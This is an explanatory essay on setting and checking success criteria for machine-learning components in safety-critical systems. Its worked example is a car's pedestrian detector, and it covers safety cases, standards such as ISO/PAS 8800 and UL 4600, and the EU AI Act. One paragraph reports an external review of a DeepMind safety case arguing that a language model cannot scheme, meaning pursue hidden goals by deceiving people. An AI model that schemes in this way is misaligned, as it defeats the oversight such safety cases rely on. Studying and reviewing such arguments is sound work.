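Sparsity measures how short an explanation is. If an image has d patches and k of them have an importance above a stated cutoff, then

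sparsity = 1 − k/d

A map that highlights 10 of 200 patches has a sparsity of 95%. People can take in a sparse explanation more quickly, but a developer can raise the sparsity score by hiding the less important patches, even if those patches affected the output.

### Calibration and people's predictions

The expected calibration error measures how far a component's stated confidence is from the share of its outputs that are correct. To calculate it, testers sort N outputs into groups with similar confidence. For each group g, they compare the average confidence with the share of correct outputs:

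calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in g − average confidence in g|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have an average confidence of 0.95 and 93% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 60% are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052.

Calibration depends on how common pedestrians are. In the earlier test of the pedestrian detector, 99.8% of the alarms were genuine, whereas in use only about 25% would be. If the detector reported a confidence of 0.998 with every alarm, its calibration error would be almost zero in the test and about 0.75 on the road. The calculation above also leaves out pedestrians the detector doesn't report, so a low error is weak evidence that it misses few of them.

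The most direct test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's outputs. Testers ask people to predict what the detector will report for a set of images, show them explanations for other images, and then ask for predictions on a new set of similar difficulty:

gain = share predicted correctly after − share predicted correctly before

If the share of correct predictions rises from 62% to 74%, the gain is 12 percentage points. A control group that sees the same images and outputs without explanations would show how much of the gain came from practice. The test also needs enough images on which the detector fails. If the detector finds 95% of the pedestrians, someone who always predicts success will be right 95% of the time without understanding the detector.

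The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) suggests measuring how relevant the available information is to a fixed set of questions. Such a score could show that the car's records contain the detector's output but not what in the image led to it. It wouldn't show whether the answers are true. Sovrano and colleagues regard truthfulness as separate from explainability, since a high-quality explanation can still be wrong.

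### Whether tested performance is enough

Some critics think good tests make explanations unnecessary. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. By this reasoning, the public can learn more about the pedestrian detector's safety from an upper bound on its miss rate than from any saliency map.

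*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) takes a similar position. It recommends thorough validation instead of relying on explanations of individual decisions. A saliency map shows which region of an image mattered to the model, but not what the model found there. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the model detected the same abnormality the doctor sees.

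Explanations also require an audience that can use them. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), about a system for detecting sepsis, questions the assumption that clinicians have the technical expertise to interrogate and debug a model. Little evidence shows that explanations help in practice. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) states that a model can be reliable without being explainable and that the benefits of explainability still need to be proven in practice. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) expect explanations to have safety benefits for cars, but observed in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that researchers had not yet rigorously explored those benefits.

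Testing can also find shortcuts. X-rays from other hospitals could expose the pneumonia detector's fault without any explanation, and images of people away from crossings could do the same for the pedestrian detector. However, testers would first have to think of separating pedestrians from crossings. The comparison with medical trials is also weaker for components with very low failure targets, because a trial of feasible size may contain no failures. The critics are probably right that explanations can't replace performance tests, but testers could still use explanations to decide what to test.

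### Interpretable models instead of explanations

By contrast, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few factors, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which ones. She also disputes the belief that readable models are generally less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

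The asthma problem would be easier to notice in a model of this kind, because a doctor could see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and correct that part of the model. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) partly supports Rudin's criticism. It warns that explanations of opaque models are approximate, can mislead and require great care in medicine.

Readable models also make some safety checks easier. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes measuring a model's maximum deviation, the largest difference between its output and that of a reference model over a stated set of inputs. If both models are decision trees with 20 possible outcomes each, an engineer can find the exact maximum by comparing at most 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of outcomes. Large image networks have no comparable shortcut.

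Rudin's advice is harder to follow for camera images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. Some image networks compare parts of a picture with stored examples that a reviewer can inspect, but the reviewer may not understand how the network computes the similarity. The advice seems stronger for a hospital risk score, or for the tracker and monitor around the pedestrian detector, than for the detector itself.

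### Explanations as corroboration

Between these positions, some researchers and regulators use explanations to support other evidence. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes research on deciding when to remove a patient's breathing tube. Removing it too early can mean reinserting it in an emergency, while waiting too long raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia. In that research, two types of explanation were useful for verifying safety at several stages of development. These were rankings of the factors by importance and counterfactual examples, which show how a patient's data would have to differ for the model to give another recommendation.

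*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to documents that Britain's health service already requires. For example, rankings of important factors would go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases would support verification. After release, hospitals would monitor whether the explanations drift. The proposal is conceptual and its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so there is no evidence yet that the approach would prevent harm.

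EASA puts the steps in nearly the reverse order of "Explainability first!". It considers explainability impractical until a controlled development process and tests have established confidence in the model's performance and intended behaviour. Explanations then add insight into the model that this process may not provide.

For the pedestrian detector, a developer might inspect saliency maps for 200 detections and find that 30 of them highlight zebra stripes. The developer then has reason to test the detector on, say, 1,000 encounters with pedestrians away from crossings. If it misses 20 of them, the developer has found a fault and measured its effect. If it misses none, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.3%, whatever the maps show. If none of the 200 maps had highlighted the stripes, the 95% upper bound on the share of maps that do so would be 1.5%. That would also be a bound on how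 often the detector relies on the stripes, but only if the maps accurately show what the detector uses.

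## The view that metrics only count as evidence within a safety argument

All the detector's scores so far depend on assumptions, such as that its test encounters resemble real ones or that its saliency maps show which inputs it uses. Supporters of safety arguments conclude that no single number can show that a component is safe. In their view, a metric becomes evidence when someone names the claim it supports and gives reasons why it supports that claim. A safety argument is a structured set of such claims, and engineers call the argument together with its evidence a safety case.

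Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the safety-argument approach to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore made operators assess their own risks and justify their own controls. ISO gives a similar reason for requesting a project-specific argument in its draft on AI in road vehicles. Applications vary so much, and the technology changes so fast, that ISO considers it impossible to prescribe in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low.

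### Claims, strategy, context and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, most often in Goal Structuring Notation. The claim they want to establish is at the top. A strategy explains how they divide a claim into smaller ones, for example by weather condition. Context defines the terms, such as the operational design domain or what counts as a miss. The evidence, such as test results, proofs and review records, is at the bottom.

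In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) suggest building the tree by asking what you want to claim, how you can prove it, what doubts you have, and how the design addresses them.

For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. The context is lit city streets at up to 60 km/h without snow, and the limit comes from the vehicle analysis. The strategy is to establish the miss rate with a fair test, then deal with conditions and faults the test may not have revealed. The table uses one metric from each of the four earlier views.

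| Claim | Metric | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is within the limit in the usual mix of conditions | 4 misses in 10,000 encounters, upper bound 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes, if the test encounters are representative and new to the detector |
| The test videos are new to the detector | 97% of training images have a recorded origin | Not yet, because the other 3,000 images could come from the test videos |
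| The miss rate is within the limit in fog | The detector finds 910 of 1,000 pedestrians in images with simulated fog | No, it misses 9% in single images, and nobody has counted encounters |
| The detector finds people away from zebra crossings | 30 of 200 saliency maps highlight the stripes | No, the maps are a reason for doubt |

The detector passed its test, but this argument doesn't yet support the top claim. Engineers could compare the 3,000 images with the test videos without retraining the detector. They also need either to run a test that counts encounters in fog or to exclude fog from the domain. They would need about 3,000 encounters away from crossings without a miss to lower the upper bound there to 0.1%.

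### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign detector

ISO/PAS 8800 applies this approach to cars. Its draft has a clause on safety arguments, part of which covers the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments. An annex to the draft gives an argument pattern for supervised learning and adds "assurance claim points", which are places in the argument tree where engineers attach a separate argument for trusting a particular link. ISO's examples attach them to an assumption, a strategy and an item of evidence. In the pedestrian example, the claim about new test videos could go in a claim point on the 4 misses.

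Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. Engineers first analyse the vehicle to set how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. They use this limit and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and cap the error in the reported position at 1.2 metres.

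Hawkins then replaces all three with one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. Hawkins says that developers have to justify the threshold by showing it satisfies the three original requirements. That justification is a qualitative argument, and it's easy to get wrong. Suppose a detector can find the sign in only 90% of frames and raises no false alarms. Its average precision is about 0.90, so it passes, although the vehicle needs a 95% detection rate.

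The position requirement has a similar problem. Hawkins proposes to show that every box that fails the overlap criterion is also outside the 1.2-metre limit. But developers need the converse, that every box outside the limit fails the overlap criterion. Otherwise the metric could count a badly placed box as correct.

The rest of the example links data and robustness to the same target. The car is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that Britain doesn't use. It also adds synthetic images because the data contain too little heavy rain. The chosen model keeps its mean average precision of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The haze result supports this only alongside evidence of how well drivers see at that haze level and how closely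 the simulated haze resembles real fog.

Some engineers find the specification incomplete. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into component error rates. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, see little guidance on combining the specification with the two older car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the specification's methods aren't yet enough for language models in vehicles.

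### AMLAS

Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York. AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The five argument fragments in the stop-sign example correspond closely to the first five stages.

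Writing the safety argument while developing the model helps a team find gaps in its evidence while it can still fix them. If the team discovers at the data stage that it can't support a claim about heavy rain, it can collect more images or change the requirement. If it waits until after training to write the argument, it may only be able to explain the gap away.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS focuses mainly on development. A safety argument that is sound when the car goes on sale can stop being valid a year later because the streets have changed.

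### UL 4600 and its indicators

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, ties measurements to claims throughout a product's life. It doesn't prescribe particular tests. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the version put to a vote requires manufacturers who claim that perception works acceptably to report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

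This view's main tool is the safety performance indicator. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines this as a measured metric with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to revise the argument. A 1% rate of missed detections on one camera becomes an indicator only once someone has stated how good the camera needs to be, given the car's other sensors. A measure of smooth cornering is an indicator only if it supports a safety claim.

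*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds a third element, exposure, which is the time or number of events over which engineers compare the metric with the threshold. Koopman and Kane's own example shows why exposure is necessary. If a manufacturer allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident doesn't refute the claim, because it may be the one allowed.

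Suppose a fleet drives 100 million km and the threshold is 4 incidents. If the true rate equals the budget, the fleet will reach the threshold by chance about 2% of the time, so a breach is strong evidence against the claim but not a refutation. If the true rate is twice the budget, the claim is false, but the fleet will reach the threshold only about 14% of the time.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. They add that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. As a partial remedy, they propose a second layer of indicators to detect accidents that no lower-level indicator predicted. UL 4600 doesn't let manufacturers rely only on counts of past accidents, and also requires indicators that give early warning.

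### Confidence as a number

An assessor who has read the whole argument still has to decide how strongly to believe the top claim. Some researchers propose to calculate this by giving each item of evidence a number and combining the numbers up the argument tree. The simplest way is to multiply them, so if a claim depends on 20 independent subclaims, each with 95% confidence, confidence in the claim is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the subclaims may be related, a cautious assessor adds up the doubts instead. Twenty doubts of 5% add up to 100%, which leaves no confidence in the claim.

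Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) reserves them for special cases. The results are always low for a large argument and hardly depend on its content.

Other methods have the opposite fault. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods and found examples with implausible results for nine. In one example, there is good evidence that the engineers have dealt with each of 21 hazards, and the method gives the top claim a support of 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that it was still present, support fell only to 0.765. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, support dropped to 0.079. With another method, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that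 the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples apply arithmetic to unsound arguments. In their approach, assessors first check the logic and resolve the known doubts, so they would stop at the remaining hazard before calculating confidence. Their new formulas also depend on why a claim has several subclaims. Confidence can rise if two kinds of evidence address the same concern in different ways. If the subclaims cover separate parts of a problem, one option is to average the confidence in each.

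The average still depends on how engineers divide the problem. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true if the engineers split one campaign, but not if each part has its own full campaign. A subclaim with 50% confidence would presumably fail the soundness check anyway, so most of the protection against a misleading average seems to come from that check, which is a non-numerical judgement.

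One of their formulas is useful even with rough inputs. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

R = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

For the pedestrian detector, take the upper bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ as the miss rate if the argument is correct. Suppose that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 20 if the argument is wrong, and that the assessor is 95% confident in the argument. Then

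R = 0.95 × 0.00092 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0034

This is more than three times the limit, and nearly three quarters of it comes from doubt about the argument. Even if the test had no misses, R would be at least 0.0025. To get R below 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to be about 99.8% confident in the argument, and it's hard to see what could justify such a precise figure.

Time is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that three such methods would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements. They assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence, and these judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours in the fastest method. An assessor could check in five minutes whether someone had signed a document, but could hardly judge in that time whether 10,000 encounters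 were representative.

### Confirmation bias and convenient claims

A developer arguing that a detector is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is difficult, or even impossible, to keep this bias out of a safety case. Railway and car standards require safety cases, so the problem affects many products.

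Critics also worry that an author can make a safety argument fit any result. In an earlier test, the pedestrian detector missed 50 of 1,000 wheelchair users. The author could narrow the claim to people on foot, and every statement in the argument would then be true. UL 4600 does not rule this out. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever creates the safety case under that standard decides what "safe" means and must show that the argument suits that meaning.

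In the stop-sign example, one requirement calls for equal numbers of images of every British road sign, but some wildlife warnings are rare in the data. The team merges them into one class and treats the data as balanced. The data meet the requirement only because the team changed the classes it counts, though this probably doesn't matter for stop signs.

Narrowing a claim is sometimes the right response. A developer can exclude dense fog from the domain if the car detects it and will not drive itself in those conditions. Excluding wheelchair users changes only the document, because the car will still encounter them. A reviewer can therefore ask what changed in the car each time a developer narrows a claim.

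Defenders of safety arguments have two main replies. Developers can set claims and thresholds before the results arrive, as UL 4600's indicators encourage, and they can write into the argument the reasons why its claims may be false, which engineers call defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to refute each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Diemert and Weber list six large arguments with 45 to 153 defeaters each.

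Such openness may be unusual in published work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. The final sample was six arguments from ten papers, and some came from the researchers' own team.

### How well reviewers find flaws

An independent reviewer can challenge what the author overlooked, but this is difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers may have to search through documents to reconstruct the argument, and that authors often assume readers know the system as well as its developers do.

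Google DeepMind had argued that a language model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deceiving people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found flaws in this argument, including an incomplete top claim, badly defined terms and unresolved defeaters. Two reviewers each examined a separate branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. The review shows that outsiders can find serious problems in a published argument, but it can't show how many they missed.

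Graydon and Holloway also describe an experiment on consistency, in which 31 master's students judged individual argument steps on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same step twice, the two scores typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. Experienced assessors may be more consistent, but a one-point difference could easily change a decision to accept a system.

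Language models can help by proposing defeaters, which are doubts about an argument. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), reviewers graded 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial arguments, one about a car's cruise control and one about the system that protects CERN's particle collider. They scored the parts of each defeater as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable. These grades measure whether a doubt is well stated, so a reviewer would still have to check whether it is justified.

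Developers could estimate how many flaws a review missed by using a method that software teams sometimes apply to code inspections. Suppose two reviewers work separately on the pedestrian detector's safety argument. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so the second list probably contains about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The true number is likely to be higher if the reviewers have similar training, since they will tend to overlook the same things.

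## How success criteria are set, and who sets them

The pedestrian detector's limit of 1 miss per 1,000 encounters is invented. A real developer has to derive such a limit, usually starting with the whole vehicle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the process in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a car's sensors or software aren't good enough for a situation. Engineers identify a hazardous behaviour, choose a benchmark, and use it to derive how much risk they will accept. They then turn this into a validation target that the system has to meet in tests. The choice of benchmark can determine whether the same test results pass or fail.

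### Four rules for acceptable risk

An absolute target, such as the failure bands in IEC 61508, is a fixed limit on failures or harm, regardless of the technology used. Railways often require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. A common rule for automated driving is positive risk balance, which requires that people come to less harm with the system than with human drivers. British safety law requires organisations to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, that is, until the next measure would cost far more than the harm it prevents.

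The detector missed 0.4 pedestrians per 1,000 encounters in its test, with a 95% upper bound of 0.92. The benchmarks in the table are invented.

| Rule | Benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute target | At most 1 miss per 1,000 encounters | Pass |
| No worse than the system replaced | The old detector missed 2 per 1,000 | Pass |
| Better than a human | An attentive driver brakes too late in 0.5 per 1,000 | Not shown, because the upper bound is above 0.5 |
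| As far as practicable | More training data would halve the misses for €2 per car | Fail until the developer collects the data |

If the old detector had missed only 0.3 per 1,000, the new one would fail that comparison even though it meets the absolute target.

The comparison with humans depends on which humans. Hawkins compares a stop-sign detector in fog with a competent driver. Accident statistics also include drunk and tired drivers, who are easier to beat. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere, and it takes the human benchmark from accident statistics. For each of three injury levels (light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal), the condition is

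k × λ_system < λ_human

Here λ is the number of such injuries per hour, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The count leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. With k = 2, the human benchmark in the table would give the detector a limit of 0.25 misses per 1,000. A test of 10,000 encounters couldn't show that the detector meets this limit, because the upper bound would be 0.3 per 1,000 even with no misses.

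A positive balance can also hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. If a car prevents many rear-end collisions but hits slightly more pedestrians than human drivers do, total injuries may still fall, and the car would then pass. BMW's condition separates injuries by severity but not by victim, so it would not reveal the transfer on its own.

Deciding whether a measure is practicable also requires calculating its cost per injury prevented. Suppose only 1 miss in 100 leads to a collision, because the driver usually brakes or the pedestrian steps back, and 1 collision in 4 causes a severe injury. A car that drives 4,500 hours in its life has 45 encounters. Halving the misses from 0.4 to 0.2 per 1,000 encounters would prevent 0.009 misses per car, and so 0.0000225 severe injuries. If the measure costs €2 per car, that is about €89,000 per severe injury prevented, which a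 developer could hardly call excessive. A second camera with the same effect at €60 per car would cost about €2.7 million per severe injury prevented, and the developer might reasonably leave it out.

### From injuries per hour to misses per encounter

A limit on injuries applies to the car, and the team that builds the detector needs a limit on misses. For short events such as a pedestrian crossing the road, BMW's engineers multiply four quantities:

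injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(failure to brake) × P(collision) × P(injury)

They set a limit on injuries, estimate the other quantities and solve for the probability of failure. The human injury rate in the next table is BMW's illustrative figure for motorway traffic jams, and the other inputs are invented for the pedestrian detector.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and fatal injuries with human drivers | 150 in 10⁹ hours | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
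| Limit for the car, with k = 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 2 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Share for pedestrians the car fails to brake for | One third | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Allowed failures to brake | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.25) | 1 per 1,000 encounters |
| Share for the detector | Nine tenths | 0.9 per 1,000 encounters |

The remaining tenth is for the brakes, the tracker and everything else that can prevent the car from stopping. The detector now narrowly fails, because its upper bound is 0.92.

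The result is very sensitive to some of the inputs. If the driver isn't watching the road, a miss might lead to a collision half the time instead of one time in 100. The car would then be allowed to fail to brake at most once in 50,000 encounters, a limit 50 times stricter for the same detector. The carmaker chose the one-third share for pedestrians rather than measuring it, and another carmaker could choose half.

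With redundancy, each sensor can fail more often than the car as a whole is allowed to. BMW's engineers give the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. If each sensor misses a pedestrian with probability p, and the misses are independent, the car fails to brake with probability 3p² − 2p³. Each sensor could then miss about 17 pedestrians per 1,000 and the car would still meet its limit of 0.9 failures per 1,000. But if, in 1 encounter per 1,000, a parked van hides the pedestrian from all three sensors until it is too late to brake, the car exceeds the limit however good the sensors are otherwise.

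Hawkins's requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres also starts from a limit for the vehicle. That limit and the expected number of signs per 1,000 miles determine the allowed probability of missing any one sign. The system architect decides in how many frames the car needs to detect each sign.

Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that the car stays within its limit on missed signs. A detector also reaches 95% if it misses one sign in 20 in every frame and finds all the others in every frame. Hawkins also allows false detections in up to 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, this could mean about 1,000 frames with a false stop sign every hour, so safety depends on the software that combines the frames. Engineers who divide a target among components therefore need to check that the components together meet the vehicle's limit, even if each one meets its own.

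The standards give limited help with setting success criteria. According to BMW's engineers, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level criterion down to components for cars that drive without supervision, but is vague about how. ISO 26262 uses tables instead of a calculation to assign an integrity level from classes of exposure, controllability and severity. That level determines how rigorous the development must be.

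### Starting from the best model

A team can also set the threshold from what its best model achieves. Suppose it trains 20 detectors, the best has an upper bound of 3 misses per 1,000 encounters, and the team writes that figure into the requirements. The requirement is realistic, so nobody wastes months on an impossible one. But it is not based on how many people the car may injure, and in this example it is more than three times the limit from the vehicle analysis.

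The model's performance is still useful if the team reports it to the people responsible for the vehicle. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report if the component falls short of its safety requirements or meets them only for some of its inputs. The vehicle engineers can then add a sensor or restrict where the car drives. If they lower the car's top speed enough to cut the share of collisions that cause a severe injury from 25% to 7.5%, the detector's limit rises from 0.9 to 3 misses per 1,000, and the best model passes.

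BMW's engineers note that if the pass mark is based on human drivers' accident rate, it may be stricter for a narrower operational design domain, because people also have fewer accidents there. At the lower speed, human drivers would also injure fewer pedestrians, so the car would be allowed fewer injuries and the detector might fail again.

Clause 9.5.5 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", covers the choice of thresholds. It belongs to the part on deriving safety requirements, which comes before the clauses on choosing the AI technology and on data, so a team that follows this order sets thresholds before it has a model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that ISO recommends for deriving the requirements. These inputs include the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition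 of its input space, safety analyses, and insufficiencies that engineers identify during operation. Because of that last input, a threshold may have to change after the car is on the road.

### Criteria at each stage

A limit on misses covers only one property, and mostly applies once there is a model to test. The next table gives possible criteria for the pedestrian detector, from requirements to operation. "Numeric" criteria compare a measurement with a threshold, "complete or not" criteria check that something exists for every item, and "judgement" criteria require a person to decide. The thresholds are again only illustrations.

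| Stage | Property | Indicator and criterion | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety | Every hazard has a requirement or a recorded reason for accepting it | Complete or not |
| | Failure rate | The limit on misses has a written derivation from the car's limit | Complete or not |
| | Explainability | The planned explanations suit drivers, assessors and investigators | Judgement |
| Data | Safety | Experts find the data representative of the streets | Judgement |
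| | Robustness | At least 500 images for each combination of light and pedestrian type | Numeric |
| | Traceability | Every image has a recorded origin and version | Complete or not |
| Training | Failure rate | The worst of five random seeds has at most 1.5 times the misses of the best | Numeric |
| | Traceability | Another team can repeat the final training run from the records | Complete or not |
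| | Explainability | Reviewers find no sign of shortcuts in 200 saliency maps | Judgement |
| Verification | Safety | An independent reviewer accepts the safety argument | Judgement |
| | Failure rate | Upper bound of at most 0.9 misses per 1,000 encounters | Numeric |
| | Robustness | The same limit for encounters in fog | Numeric |
| | Traceability | Every requirement has a linked test | Complete or not |
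| | Explainability | The deletion score is better than for a random order of pixels | Numeric |
| Integration | Safety | The car stops in time in all 500 staged crossings | Numeric |
| | Failure rate | No more misses on the car's chip than on the development computer | Numeric |
| | Robustness | The limit on misses also holds with a dirty lens | Numeric |
| | Explainability | At least 90% of test drivers can say why the car braked | Numeric |
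| Operation | Safety | Severe injuries per hour stay within the car's limit | Numeric |
| | Failure rate | Known misses per 1,000 encounters stay within the limit | Numeric |
| | Robustness | Known misses in rain and fog stay within their own limits | Numeric |
| | Traceability | Every emergency braking has a complete record | Complete or not |
| | Explainability | Investigators can give a convincing cause for each serious miss | Judgement |

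Some combinations are missing because they have no obvious criterion. A data set has no failure rate, for example.

Success criteria for failure rate and robustness are mostly numeric, while those for traceability concern completeness. Explainability depends on judgement at three of its five stages, and its two numeric criteria are weaker than they look. The limit of 0.9 misses comes from an injury budget, but nobody can calculate from that budget how many drivers need to understand why the car braked, so the 90% figure is also a judgement. ADR Association's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* notes a lack of systematic ways to build explainability into the machine-learning lifecycle, especially where safety is essential.

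The SAFEXPLAIN project tried to fit AI into an existing safety process. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) says deep learning conflicts with the need for deterministic software that either passes or fails its tests. In response, the project produced *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex that developers use alongside conventional functional safety management. It keeps the traditional V-shaped lifecycle and adds the phases that AI needs.

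According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, this lifecycle covers the training and validation data, the training process and the model's use in operation. In the project's safety architectures, a trained model can supply additional safety information, intervene in managing safety, or carry out the safety function itself. A detector that only adds information to a conventional radar braking system could presumably have looser criteria than one that must trigger the brakes alone.

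SAFEXPLAIN also produced a report called *Requirements, Success Criteria and platforms*. According to CORDIS, its success criteria apply to each milestone of the project. After 18 months, the partners had met all or nearly all of their requirements. The criteria assess whether the researchers achieved what they had planned, so a developer can't use them to set a pass mark for a component.

### What EU law requires

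Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, on risk management for high-risk systems, combines two approaches to acceptable risk. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The feasibility requirement doesn't mention cost, so on a literal reading it is stricter than the British rule, and leaving out the €60 camera would be hard to justify. The article doesn't specify who judges the remaining risk. Presumably the provider judges it first, and an outside body may check the result for products that need independent assessment.

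Providers also have to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to its intended purpose. Article 9 specifies no metric, failure rate or confidence level, so providers choose their own thresholds. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms had criticised a draft of the act for setting no testable level of quality, and this wording only partly answers that criticism.

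These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed how they apply to some products.

| AI system | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as some that control road traffic or power supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
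| Safety components of medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | Through new requirements under the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of cars, trains and aircraft | Through the laws for each sector | "In due course" |

The pedestrian detector is in the last row, so Article 9 doesn't directly apply to it. For aircraft, the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components. For machinery, the new requirements have to reflect those in the act, which seems to leave less room to depart from them.

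Two further provisions give providers some control over whether the duties apply. Under the regulation, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Convenience and performance optimisation don't count, so classification depends partly on how the provider describes the product. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. If a manufacturer retrains a medical model every year, it may be hard to tell which update is significant.

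### Standards that leave the number open

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that harmonised standards will set out in detail how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform with the duties it covers. Delays to the standards were one reason for the new dates. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have made the start of the duties depend on whether standards or other support were available. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, so the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

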